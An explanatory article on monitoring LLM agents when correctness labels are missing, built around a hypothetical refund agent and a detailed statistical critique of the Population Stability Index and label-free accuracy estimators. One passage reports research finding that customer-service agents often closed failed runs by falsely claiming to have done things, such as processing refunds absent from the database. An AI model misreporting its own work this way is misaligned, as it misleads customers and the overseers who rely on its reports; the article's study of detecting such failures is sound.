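# Monitoring LLM agents when ground truth is unavailable, and why the Population Stability Index fits them poorly

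## What does it mean to monitor an agent without ground truth?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in response to text. An LLM agent uses such a model to carry out a task over several steps. The model calls tools, such as a database query or a payment function, and uses the results to determine the next step. Monitoring begins once the agent is handling real cases. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, defines monitoring as collecting and analysing runtime data to determine whether a system continues to operate as expected.

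The obvious way to monitor a system is to compare what it did with what it should have done. A trusted statement of whether a result was right is called ground truth, or a label. If every case had a label, monitoring would mostly mean counting errors each week. Most teams lack those labels, and many track drift metrics instead. Banks have long used one called the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares a quantity's current distribution with its distribution in an earlier period. Whether this practice also works for LLM agents is disputed.

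### The refund agent

Our example is a hypothetical online shop, with made-up figures, whose agent handles refund requests. The agent looks up the order and the shop's policy, verifies the customer's identity, then issues the refund, refuses it or escalates the request to a member of staff. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from request to final result. A trace is the record of a run: messages, written reasoning, tool calls with their arguments, tool results and final output. Here is a short trace.

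| Step | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | A customer reports that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and wants the money back |
| 2 | Tool call and result | Look up order 4471: $60, delivered 19 days ago |
| 3 | Tool call and result | Look up policy on damaged goods: full refund within 30 days of delivery |
| 4 | Written reasoning | Day 19 falls inside the limit; check identity before paying |
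| 5 | Tool call and result | Verify identity by emailed code: match |
| 6 | Tool call and result | Issue refund of $60 on order 4471: accepted |
| 7 | Final output | A message confirming that $60 will go back to the card |

This looks like good work and may be, but the table doesn't contain enough information to label it. We would need to know whether the kettle was really cracked, whether the person who typed in the code was the account's owner or someone else with access to the owner's email, and whether the money arrived. We can't answer any of these questions from the trace alone, though the shop's payment records can settle the last one.

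The trace is still much more informative than the closing message. Naveed and colleagues point out that a final response can hide loops, invalid arguments, half-finished tasks, or an unsafe action the agent took to reach a correct answer. The customer would have received the same message if the refund agent had skipped step 5.

### Drift, windows and proxies

To notice change, the shop's team compares the latest seven days, its current window, with February, its reference window. The reference window is the earlier period that counts as normal. Drift is any change over time in the distribution of inputs, outputs or behaviour. If the agent escalated 10% of requests in February and 18% in the latest seven days, its behaviour has drifted. The agent may have got worse, it may have become more careful, or the requests may have become harder.

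Input drift, which statisticians also call covariate shift, means that the mix of requests changes while the right answer to each stays the same. After a holiday, unwanted gifts might go from 5% of requests to 25%, with the rules on gifts exactly as before. Concept drift means that the right answer to the same request changes. Say the shop cuts its limit for damaged goods from 30 days to 14 on the first of March. The kettle request, word for word the same, deserved a refund on the last day of February and deserves a refusal a day later. An agent that keeps working from an old copy of the policy will go on issuing, refusing and escalating in the same proportions as before, and it will be wrong about every damaged item between day 15 and day 30. Nothing in its inputs or outputs has moved. (Vocabulary varies: Naveed and colleagues use "feature drift" for a shift in the inputs and "prediction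 drift" for a shift in the outputs.)

A proxy is something observable that a team monitors in place of correctness. The shop might track how many customers write again within a week of their refund decision. That figure is easy to collect and will probably rise if the agent starts promising refunds that never arrive, but it won't rise if the agent starts paying people who have no claim, since they have no reason to write. Naveed and colleagues also distinguish a property from its proxy, noting that a team can see prediction drift without labels, but that drift alone does not establish that performance has fallen.

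### Why the labels are missing

Practitioners often complain about missing ground truth. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources report that ground truth is unavailable for monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists missing ground truth among the barriers to checking whether a system still works. But "unavailable" covers several situations, and what helps in one may be useless in another.

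Sometimes the label arrives late. The shop may not learn that a returned parcel held a brick until the warehouse opens it, perhaps three weeks after the agent issued the refund. An error rate based on such discoveries measures the agent as it was three weeks ago, and the team may have rewritten its instructions twice since then. Some labels never arrive because someone intervened. A supervisor who stops a suspicious refund also prevents the loss that would have confirmed the suspicion. Naveed and colleagues count this removal of labels by corrective action as part of the same problem.

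Human review also takes a lot of time. If a reviewer who knows the policy needs ten minutes per trace, a company with 1,000 runs a day would need about 167 hours of review daily, or about twenty full-time reviewers. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a team that lacked the annotators to label all its training and evaluation cases. The team instead had experts spell out the logic of each step, turned that logic into code, checked the code with the experts and ran it over historical cases. The resulting labeller reads logged snapshots and cannot serve as a production tool, so it could label past cases but not current traffic. The pressure on reviewers is general, since most teams still rely on human judgement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of the production agents it studied depend primarily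 on human evaluation.

A third difficulty is that labels may exist for some decisions and not for others. Statisticians call these selective labels, and the standard example is bail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. If a judge denies bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come to trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive well beyond criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out. Refund refusals are similar. Suppose the agent refuses 200 requests in a month, 40 of them wrongly, and 8 of those 40 customers complain. Counting complaints would give an error rate of 4% among refusals, when the true rate is 20%. Another year of complaints would give the shop more labels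 with the same bias. Asking customers for feedback may not help much either. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy.

Some tasks have more than one acceptable result. For the cracked kettle, a refund is fine, a replacement might be too, and escalation is defensible if the customer's photograph is blurred. Two experienced staff members could choose differently without either being wrong, so checking against a single stored answer would mark good runs as failures. The labels that do exist can also be wrong. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents school mathematics problems and a calculator whose output they occasionally corrupted, so they knew what the tool had returned and what the model later used. They then audited the labels that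 automatic detectors gave the traces. Labels for whether an agent had verified a tool's output did worst under human review, with a kappa of 0.29 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level).

Finally, a failure may leave no error message. This matters most for the refund agent, because the best evidence comes from customer service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs by models from eight families on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark in which the final state of a database shows whether the task succeeded. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent closed by claiming to have done something it had not done, such as processing a refund that was not in the database. That is about one in ten of all runs in those two domains. In the telecom domain, where a simulated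 user could check the state independently, the agent made such false claims in 3% of failed runs, though Advani cautions that one such domain cannot isolate the cause. Advani classified the closing messages by word patterns, and a hand check of 200 messages agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases. The rate could well be different in a live shop, but the same kind of failure could happen there, and an alarm that detects only crashes would miss it.

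*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested such an alarm by altering 374 tool calls so that the content was wrong but the format was still valid. The alarm, which reacted to repeated tool errors, fired on 3.2% of the altered traces and 3.5% of the unaltered traces for the same tasks, so the alterations did not make it fire more often. The refund agent would make a similar error if it issued a payment on order 4417 instead of 4471. Both orders exist, and the payment function accepts either.

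### Unlabelled and unobservable

With enough effort, a shop could get many of these labels by waiting for the warehouse, paying reviewers, phoning customers who were refused, or reading its own payment records. Other facts about a run leave no trace evidence, so a reviewer could not recover them from the trace even with unlimited time.

Which model did the work is often such a fact. Suppose the shop rents its model from a provider through an API, a network address to which it sends requests. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing that address. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure changes among the reasons, and notes that users have no guarantee that the model stays the same. The best available count comes from *Log Probability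 Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The researchers had no ground truth either, and had to write to some of the providers to ask. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, discloses that requests flagged by automated detection as high-risk cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2 as a fallback, so two requests addressed to the same model can end up at different ones.

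A provider can usually observe what a shop cannot, but it can see a change without recognising the damage. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic hurt its coding agent, Claude Code, with three changes to the software around its models in March and April 2026. One was a bug that discarded the agent's earlier reasoning on every later turn once a session had sat idle for over an hour. Another was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had a full record of what it had changed, yet its internal usage and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem, and early complaints were hard to tell from ordinary variation in user feedback. The API was unaffected, so a customer who watched only the underlying model would have found nothing wrong.

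Reasoning that is missing from the trace is even harder to monitor. In the calculator experiment, the gap that Adeniji and colleagues found most often was a silent override, in which the model replaced a corrupted value with another one without calling the tool again. The trace then contains a new number but no record of a check, and the model may have recomputed the sum internally or guessed. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) describes the general difficulty in terms of propositions, the true-or-false statements that a monitor needs to evaluate. An LLM's output may reveal only part of the information needed to evaluate them, and a monitor often has to infer the rest from the history. For instance, step 4 of the refund trace mentions the 30-day limit, but that does not prove the limit determined the decision.

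To address these problems, a team needs disclosure from the provider, fuller logging, or indirect evidence, rather than more reviewers. One source of indirect evidence is a probe set, a fixed set of inputs that the team sends on a schedule to see whether the responses change.

### Rath's claim

Rath (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Agent Drift* that PSI and the monitoring systems around it are "ill-suited" to agents for two separate reasons: ground truth is often unavailable, and behavioural metrics are multi-dimensional. The claim appears in a survey of earlier work and still needs evidence. Rath proposes a different index, but no experiment in the paper compares it with PSI. All 847 workflows are simulated, with the first 20 interactions of each as the reference window and labels derived from the simulation's own parameters. Rath also defines agent drift as progressive degradation,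 which makes it harmful by definition, whereas PSI registers change of any kind.

PSI can be computed without ground truth because its formula uses only the share of cases in each bin during two periods. This is a large part of why people use it. But without labels, nobody knows whether a higher index means worse work. That is a fair complaint, but it also applies to a bail model, so it gives no reason yet to treat agents as a special case. Testing it requires runs that do have labels, such as those on a benchmark with a checkable database. One can then see whether the index rises when the failure rate rises and stays put when it does not.

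PSI would struggle with the many dimensions of agent behaviour even if every run had a label. It summarises one quantity at a time, while a refund run has an outcome, an amount, a sequence of calls, their arguments and a lot of text. Suppose the team computes an index for each tool's share of calls. If the agent starts paying before it verifies identity instead of after, those shares don't change and every index stays at zero. The team can test for this kind of blind spot without ground truth about refunds by planting a known change, such as the reversed order, in recorded traces and checking which scores move. Plain PSI would catch this change if the team had thought to bin runs by whether verification came before payment, which suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing beforehand what to measure.

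## What does the Population Stability Index compute, and what do its thresholds mean?

PSI comes from credit scoring. A lender that decides on thousands of loans often uses a model called a scorecard. It gives each applicant points for attributes such as age, income and recent credit enquiries, then converts the total into a probability of default. Default usually means three missed payments within twelve months. If a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted probability of 5%, it should see about five defaults. But du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* that the lender can't make that comparison until the year is over. In the meantime, it can check whether today's applicants resemble the people whose records it used to build the scorecard. If they don't, it has reason to doubt the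 predictions.

PSI is the most widely used measure of that resemblance. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name to Lewis, who published an introduction to credit scoring in 1994.

### The formula and the bands

The bank sorts its applicants into B bins by score, often ten bins of equal size. Write rᵢ for the share of cases in bin i during the reference window and cᵢ for the share during the current window. Then

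PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the bins. If a bin has grown, both factors are positive, and if it has shrunk, both are negative. No bin can therefore contribute less than zero, and the index is zero only if every share has stayed the same.

For the refund agent, the bins can be the three outcomes of a run. Suppose they moved as follows.

| Outcome | Reference share | Current share | Difference | Log of ratio | Contribution |
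|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund issued | 70% | 60% | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Refund refused | 20% | 25% | +0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| Escalated to staff | 10% | 15% | +0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.047 |

Refusals and escalations both rose by five percentage points, but escalations contribute almost twice as much to the index because they started from a smaller share. A rise from 50% to 55% would contribute only 0.005.

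Multiplying out the bracket splits the index into two sums, Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ / rᵢ) and Σ rᵢ ln(rᵢ / cᵢ). Each is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The first averages ln(cᵢ / rᵢ) over the current cases, where cᵢ / rᵢ is how many times as common a case's bin is now as it was in the reference window. The second averages ln(rᵢ / cᵢ) over the reference cases. The two usually differ (here they are 0.024 and 0.023), but their sum doesn't depend on which window comes first. Potgieter and colleagues credit this symmetrised KL divergence to Harold Jeffreys, who introduced it in the 1940s.

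Lewis also supplied the thresholds. A PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and one above 0.25 indicates a material change that may require a new model. The refund agent is stable by this standard, although it now escalates 50% more cases. At 1,000 requests a day, that means 50 extra cases a day for the staff.

Potgieter and colleagues object that the thresholds aren't tied to any defined size of shift or to the number of cases. The thresholds also vary between sources. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) gives 0.02 and 0.10 as the common cut-offs, which would make a PSI of 0.047 a moderate drift.

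PSI also doesn't depend on what the bins mean. Folpmers (2021) notes in *Probability of Default* that it does not reflect how risky each group of borrowers is. Similarly, the shop would get 0.047 if refusals had risen from 10% to 15% and escalations from 20% to 25%, a change that could have quite different consequences for its customers.

### How large PSI gets when nothing has changed

Two samples from the same distribution rarely have identical shares, so the shop would see a PSI above zero even if neither its agent nor its customers had changed. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, a doctoral dissertation, complained that banks used the bands without reference to error rates. Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, who supervised the dissertation, later published the missing result. When nothing has changed, PSI behaves approximately like

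(1/N + 1/M) × χ²(B − 1)

where N and M are the numbers of cases in the two windows. The second factor is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, the random quantity that results from adding the squares of B − 1 independent standard normal variables. Its average is B − 1.

For small changes, ln(cᵢ / rᵢ) is close to (cᵢ − rᵢ) / rᵢ, so each bin contributes about (cᵢ − rᵢ)² / rᵢ. If the bin's true share is pᵢ in both windows, the difference between the observed shares has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/N + 1/M). Dividing by pᵢ gives an average contribution of about (1 − pᵢ)(1/N + 1/M). The true shares add up to one, so the average PSI over all B bins is about (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M).

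The table applies the result to windows of equal size. The last column gives the 5% limit, which PSI exceeds in one out of twenty windows when the distribution has not changed.

| Bins | Runs per window | Average PSI with no change | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

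Suppose the shop sorts refund amounts into ten bins and compares 100 runs with 100 runs. Even with no change, its PSI would average 0.18, well inside the band that calls for investigation, and about one window in five would exceed 0.25. The three outcomes show the opposite problem, a clear change that falls in Lewis's stable band. With 1,000 runs per window, their PSI of 0.047 is about four times the 5% limit, and chance alone would produce a value that high in roughly one window in 120,000. With 100 runs per window, nearly a third of unchanged windows would reach 0.047, so the same value would be weak evidence of a change.

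The chi-square approximation is good for reasonably large windows. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, simulated 10,000 pairs of unchanged windows with ten bins and 500 cases each, and found an average PSI of 0.0183, close to the 0.0180 the formula predicts. They recommend at least 400 cases in the smaller window and at least five expected cases in every bin. Below that, false alarms are more common than the formula predicts. Potgieter and colleagues compared simulated windows of 50 cases with a reference whose shares were known exactly, which gives the same factor of 0.02 as two windows of 100. With ten bins and no change, 23.6% of the simulated PSI values reached 0.25, compared with about 19% predicted by the chi-square formula.

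For large windows, the fixed bands almost never produce a false alarm. du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, ran a million simulations at each of four sample sizes from 1,000 to a million, and PSI never reached 0.10. Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.10. With ten bins, the chance of crossing 0.25 was 55% with 50 cases and 0.03% with 500. They treat the result for 500 cases as a missed alarm. That is partly a matter of definition, because more data should bring the index closer to its true value of 0.10, which is below 0.25. But a rule is hard to defend if the same shift crosses its threshold more than half the time with 50 cases and almost never with 500.

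A team can misapply the chi-square result by leaving out one of its terms. The term 1/N drops out if the reference shares are fixed and known, but the shop estimated its February shares from a sample, so it has to keep both terms. Ba (2026) calculates in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that, with five bins and equal windows, omitting one term raises a test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 31%.

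### Choosing bins, and empty bins

PSI depends on how the bins are drawn. du Pisanie and Visagie give an example with ten bins that each held 10% of the population when the bank built its scorecard. The shares now alternate between 5% and 15%, which gives a PSI of 0.275, high enough to reject the model. Merging each bin with its neighbour leaves five bins that each hold 20%, as they did at the start, so PSI is zero. For the refund agent, merging issued and refused refunds into one bin, "settled without staff", would cut PSI from 0.047 to 0.023.

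Each added bin increases the noise and leaves fewer cases per bin, so more bins aren't always better. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend 10 to 20 for credit risk, either following the bank's rating grades or holding equal numbers of cases. They also advise reporting results for several choices of bins. Equal-width bins work badly for skewed quantities. Refund amounts are probably skewed, and a few expensive orders could stretch the range and leave most runs in the lowest bin.

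PSI is infinite if a bin has cases in one window and none in the other, because the bin's ratio is then zero or involves a division by zero. This happened in a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, even though the amount a customer owed had the same distribution in both periods. The bin for very large debts was empty in the first period and held a handful of customers in the second.

Ba describes two common remedies, setting the affected term to zero and merging bins until none is empty. A third is to replace the zero with a small constant. Each involves a choice that can decide the result. Suppose the refund agent issued no partial refunds in February but now issues them in 2% of runs. Replacing the zero with 0.0001 makes the new bin contribute 0.11 to the index, while 0.000001 makes it contribute 0.20. Setting the term to zero removes the only bin in which the new behaviour appears.

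### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to replace 0.10 and 0.25 with a chi-square limit based on the number of bins and cases. Ba shows that for large samples this is equivalent to the G-test, a long-established test of whether two sets of counts come from the same distribution, so a team could run the G-test instead. When counts are small, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest simulation. The analyst draws many samples of the current window's size from the reference shares, computes PSI for each and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of them exceed. This method treats the reference shares as exact, so it works best with a large reference window.

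Even with a correct limit, PSI tests only whether anything has changed at all, which is sometimes the right thing to test. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses PSI with the chi-square result to check whether an online experiment has spread its users evenly over buckets, where any real departure from the planned shares is a fault. Loan applicants, however, are never exactly the same from one year to the next. With 100,000 cases and ten bins, du Pisanie and Visagie found that the test almost always rejected stability when the bin shares alternated between 9.9% and 10.1%, a difference that few banks would want to rebuild a scorecard over.

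du Pisanie and Visagie therefore propose that the bank first decide how large a change matters. Their statistic is the largest relative change in any bin, max |cᵢ − rᵢ| / rᵢ, and the bank compares it with a tolerance of its own choosing, such as 20%. For the refund agent, the relative changes are 14%, 25% and 50%, so the statistic is 50%. It points directly to the rise in escalations that PSI obscured. Chance still requires some allowance. In their setup of ten bins, of which six counted, a tolerance of 20% led to a 5% limit of 43% with 1,000 cases and 22% with 100,000. The statistic is also sensitive to small bins. In the later simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues it reached 24% for income, whose distribution had not changed, because one income group held only about 3% of customers.

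The same review suggests two other measures. One is the overlap, Σ min(cᵢ, rᵢ), which is 0.90 for the refund agent, so a tenth of the distribution has moved to a different outcome. This is easy to explain to a manager. The other divides each bin's change by the standard deviation of a single case, √(rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)), and averages the results, weighted by the reference shares. It is 0.19 for the refund agent, above the 0.1 that du Pisanie and colleagues recommend as a sign of practical importance. But in their last example they needed a threshold of 0.05 to catch every attribute they had shifted, so this rule of thumb isn't settled either.

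Potgieter and colleagues instead build a tolerance into a chi-square statistic, with separate limits for closer monitoring and for rebuilding the model. They say they want to separate practical from statistical significance, but their recommended tolerance is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 groups of 500, the lower tolerance is about 15 borrowers per group, a very small change to call material.

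Sudjianto and Burakov instead give PSI a standard error, which measures how much the index would vary from sample to sample. For the refund agent with 1,000 runs per window, their formula gives a standard error of 0.0098 and a 95% interval from 0.028 to 0.066. An interval is useful because it shows both the size of a shift and the precision of the estimate. However, their formula treats the differences cᵢ − rᵢ as fixed weights, although these come from the same samples as the logarithms. Ba's general variance formula lets both vary, which gives a standard error of 0.019 and an interval from 0.009 to 0.085.

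Sudjianto and Burakov's significance test has a more serious problem. To decide whether there has been any change, they divide PSI by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. As Ba explains, the variance behind this normal approximation vanishes when the two distributions are equal, which is the case the test has to handle. Near equality, the square of their standard error is roughly (1/N + 1/M) times PSI, so the ratio behaves like the square root of a chi-square variable, which with ten bins averages about 2.9 instead of zero. A one-sided test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm in about 97% of unchanged windows with ten bins, and in about 26% with three. The chi-square limit is better for detecting a change, and a corrected interval is useful once the distributions differ.

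### Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Jensen-Shannon

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of cases at or below each value. For a continuous quantity such as the refund amount, it needs no bins, which avoids much of the trouble above. But the values must have an order, and for categories the result depends on the order chosen. With the refund outcomes ordered as issued, refused, escalated, the statistic is 0.10, but with refusals first, the same data give 0.05. Du Pisanie and colleagues raise this problem for the channel through which customers apply for credit, such as a branch, a website or a phone call.

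They also show that the test flags very small changes when samples are large. When the share of men among 100,000 customers rose from 50% to 50.5%, the p-value was 0.15%, meaning that if the underlying share had not changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one sample in 670. PSI with a chi-square limit has the same weakness, as would any consistent test of exact equality.

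Jensen-Shannon divergence is more closely related to PSI. It computes the KL divergence of each window from the average of the two windows, then averages the two results. It stays finite when a bin is empty in one window, because the average for that bin is still above zero, and it can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. For small changes, it is about one eighth of PSI, and for the refund agent it is 0.0058. A team that switched from PSI to Jensen-Shannon divergence and kept 0.10 as its threshold would therefore have made its monitor far less sensitive without meaning to.

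Sudjianto and Burakov prefer PSI for monitoring because it is more sensitive, while Ba recommends Jensen-Shannon whenever some categories are small. For small changes, the two measures differ in sensitivity mostly because they differ in scale, so much of the difference disappears once each has its own threshold. In simulations by Karasan and Hekimoğlu with 200 cases per window, Jensen-Shannon raised false alarms about 4.3% of the time and PSI up to 6.1%, against a target of 5%. PSI detected 32% of the real changes and Jensen-Shannon 27%. How each measure handles empty bins is probably a better reason to choose between them than sensitivity.

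### Why PSI suits a scorecard

A scorecard reduces each applicant to one number, so an index for one variable can cover the whole output. The inputs are a fixed list of attributes, and the calculation stays the same until the bank rebuilds the model. Du Pisanie and Visagie list this repeatability as an advantage of scorecards, since a customer gets the same decision each time unless their risk profile changes. If the distribution of scores moves, then either the applicants or the measurement of their attributes must have changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a measurement problem in which a new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's credit record. Every customer then has one more enquiry on file and appears riskier, even though their actual risk is the same.

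Banks also tend to have plenty of cases. Du Pisanie and colleagues report that a typical South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product. With ten bins and 10,000 cases per window, chance alone produces an average PSI of only 0.0018, so a value above 0.10 almost certainly reflects a real change, though the bands can miss smaller ones. But Potgieter and colleagues point to some portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers, where a single borrower who changes group can push PSI across a threshold.

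Above all, the bank knows after twelve months which of the customers it accepted have defaulted. It can then compare actual defaults with predicted ones and see whether the scorecard was still accurate when PSI rose. Until then, PSI only has to serve as an early warning.

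## Can a drift score show that performance has fallen?

A team without labels can still use PSI to detect a shift in distribution, but it can't infer from that shift that the agent has got worse.

### Same index, opposite results

Suppose the refund agent gets 95% of easy requests right and 60% of hard ones, and the team can tell whether a request is easy or hard when it arrives. In the reference window, 80% of requests were easy, so the agent's accuracy was 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. The team computes PSI over two bins, easy and hard. Four things might happen next.

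| Change | PSI | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy/hard mix moves from 80/20 to 50/50 | 0.42 | 77.5% |
| Mix moves from 80/20 to 58/42 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Mix moves from 80/20 to 95/5 | 0.23 | 93% |
| Mix stays at 80/20, refund policy changes | 0 | 79% |

Drift monitoring is meant to catch changes like the move to 50/50, where PSI is well above 0.25 and accuracy has dropped by more than ten points. But the moves to 58/42 and 95/5 give the same PSI, although the agent does worse after the first and better after the second. The last row is the earlier example of a shortened time limit for damaged goods, with the agent still following the old policy. One request in ten falls between the new limit and the old one, and all of these requests are easy. The agent's accuracy on them has fallen from 95% to 5%.

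This follows from the formula. If the agent's accuracy in each bin, aᵢ, stays the same, overall accuracy changes by Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × aᵢ. PSI multiplies the same differences by ln(cᵢ / rᵢ) instead of aᵢ, so it doesn't reflect which requests the agent is bad at. It also doesn't show whether a bin's share rose or fell, because the logarithm always has the same sign as the difference, and their product is never negative. A change in the aᵢ themselves, like the one after the policy change, doesn't affect PSI.

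Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, make the same objection to monitoring input drift in general. Drift scores aren't in units of performance, and they don't show whether performance has risen or fallen, or by how much.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how often a shift does harm. The researchers removed a group from the training data in four tabular datasets, so that each model would do badly on that group, and then gradually brought it back. This produced 7,273 shifts, counting repeats. A test with access to the true errors detected a higher average error in only 1,218 of them, about one in six, and a larger share of big errors in 2,971. Some of the other shifts may have done harm too small to detect. Although the shifts were designed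 to do harm, an alarm on every one would often have been false.

If the shop has labels from February, it can do better than PSI by measuring the agent's February accuracy on easy and hard requests separately, multiplying each by that type's current share of requests, and adding the results. For the 50/50 mix this gives the correct accuracy, 77.5%, without any new labels. This is called importance weighting because it counts each hard February case 2.5 times (0.50 / 0.20) and each easy one 0.625 times. It works only if the agent is still 95% right on easy requests and 60% right on hard ones, which the shop can't confirm from unlabelled traffic.

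### Why unlabelled data can't settle the matter

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that every method needs some assumption of this kind. Write x for a request, y for the right answer and f(x) for the model's answer. The model's current accuracy is

Σ p(x) × P(y = f(x) | x)

where the sum runs over all possible requests. Unlabelled traffic shows how common each request is, p(x), and how the model answers it, f(x). But it contains no information about P(y | x), the probability of each right answer given the request. The shop knows this only for the reference window.

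They show that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined if and only if the assumptions leave only one possible P(y | x). With only one, the sum can be computed. If two fit the data, they give different probabilities for the right answer to some requests, and some classifiers would have one accuracy under the first and another under the second. In general, finding a model's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model.

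Suppose a much simpler agent pays if the customer attaches a photograph and refuses otherwise. In February, 50 of every 100 customers had a valid claim. Of those 50, 45 attached a photograph, and so did 15 of the 50 without a valid claim. The agent correctly paid 45 customers and correctly refused 35, so it got 80 of every 100 decisions right. In March, the share of requests with a photograph rose from 60% to 78%, which gives a PSI of 0.15. The shop can think of three explanations.

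| Explanation | What stays as it was in February | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More customers of the sort who send photographs | How often a request is valid, given whether it has a photograph | 78 |
| A bad batch of kettles | How often people with and without valid claims attach photographs | 86 |
| Fraudsters have started faking photographs | The number of valid claims, and how many of them include photographs | 62 |

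All three explanations fit the data perfectly, so accuracy may have fallen slightly, fallen a lot or risen. A million more unlabelled requests would give a more precise estimate of the 78% but would not help separate the explanations. The new customers are an example of covariate shift, and the bad batch is an example of label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes while the cases behind each answer look the same as before. Garg and colleagues use the same two shifts in an example with overlapping bell curves, and show that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. So no single method can be right in both situations unless someone specifies which one applies.

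Estimation can still work, because someone at the shop may well know about the kettles. But the estimate then depends on that person being right, and its error bars won't include the chance that they're wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually returns a probability along with its answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 90% of the answers given a 90% probability are correct. The average probability is then an estimate of the classifier's accuracy. NannyML, a software library for monitoring models, extends this idea to other performance measures in a method called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE).

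Suppose a separate fraud model assigns four refund requests fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and flags those above 0.5. If the probabilities are calibrated, the two flagged requests should contain 1.7 frauds and 0.3 false alarms on average. The other two should contain 0.4 missed frauds and 1.6 honest customers. The expected accuracy is therefore (1.7 + 1.6) / 4, or 82.5%, and 1.7 / 2, or 85%, of the flags should be correct. With a few thousand requests, the same calculation gives a usable estimate of nearly any measure based on counts of right and wrong answers.

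CBPE's weak point is calibration, because a model that was calibrated in February may not be calibrated in March. For example, a model that is 88% confident about every request, easy or hard, is perfectly calibrated on the 80/20 mix, where it is right 88% of the time. On the 50/50 mix, its average confidence is still 88% but its accuracy is 77.5%, so CBPE would miss the whole drop.

Białek and colleagues propose a fix, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). They train an auxiliary classifier to tell reference inputs from current ones. They use its probabilities to calculate how much more common each reference case has become, and use that as the case's importance weight. They then recalibrate the original model's confidence on the weighted reference cases and run CBPE with the recalibrated confidence. In the example, the hard February cases would count for more, so a confidence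 of 88% would become 77.5%.

PAPE still assumes covariate shift, and Białek and colleagues state that it fails if the right answer to the same input changes. It also needs reference cases that resemble the current ones. If the shop starts selling furniture, no weighting of the February cases can represent a damaged sofa. The weights are also harder to estimate when the inputs have many dimensions, so PAPE works best on data with few columns.

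Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues propose, uses confidence only to sort cases above or below a threshold, not as a probability. Suppose the model made 120 errors on 1,000 labelled reference cases. ATC sets the threshold so that 120 of those cases fall below it. If 22% of current cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 22%. The cases below the threshold needn't be the ones the model got wrong, as long as the share below it still matches the error rate when the data shift.

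They often match on image and text benchmarks. Garg and colleagues put ATC's average error at 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points across several well-known datasets, although their results also include an error of 7.1 points for a collection of online comments. Other methods typically had errors two to four times as large. However, when the new images showed kinds of animals or objects missing from training, such as new breeds within a known class, even the best variant was off by roughly 7 to 18 points. This is worrying because unfamiliar cases are a large part of why people monitor.

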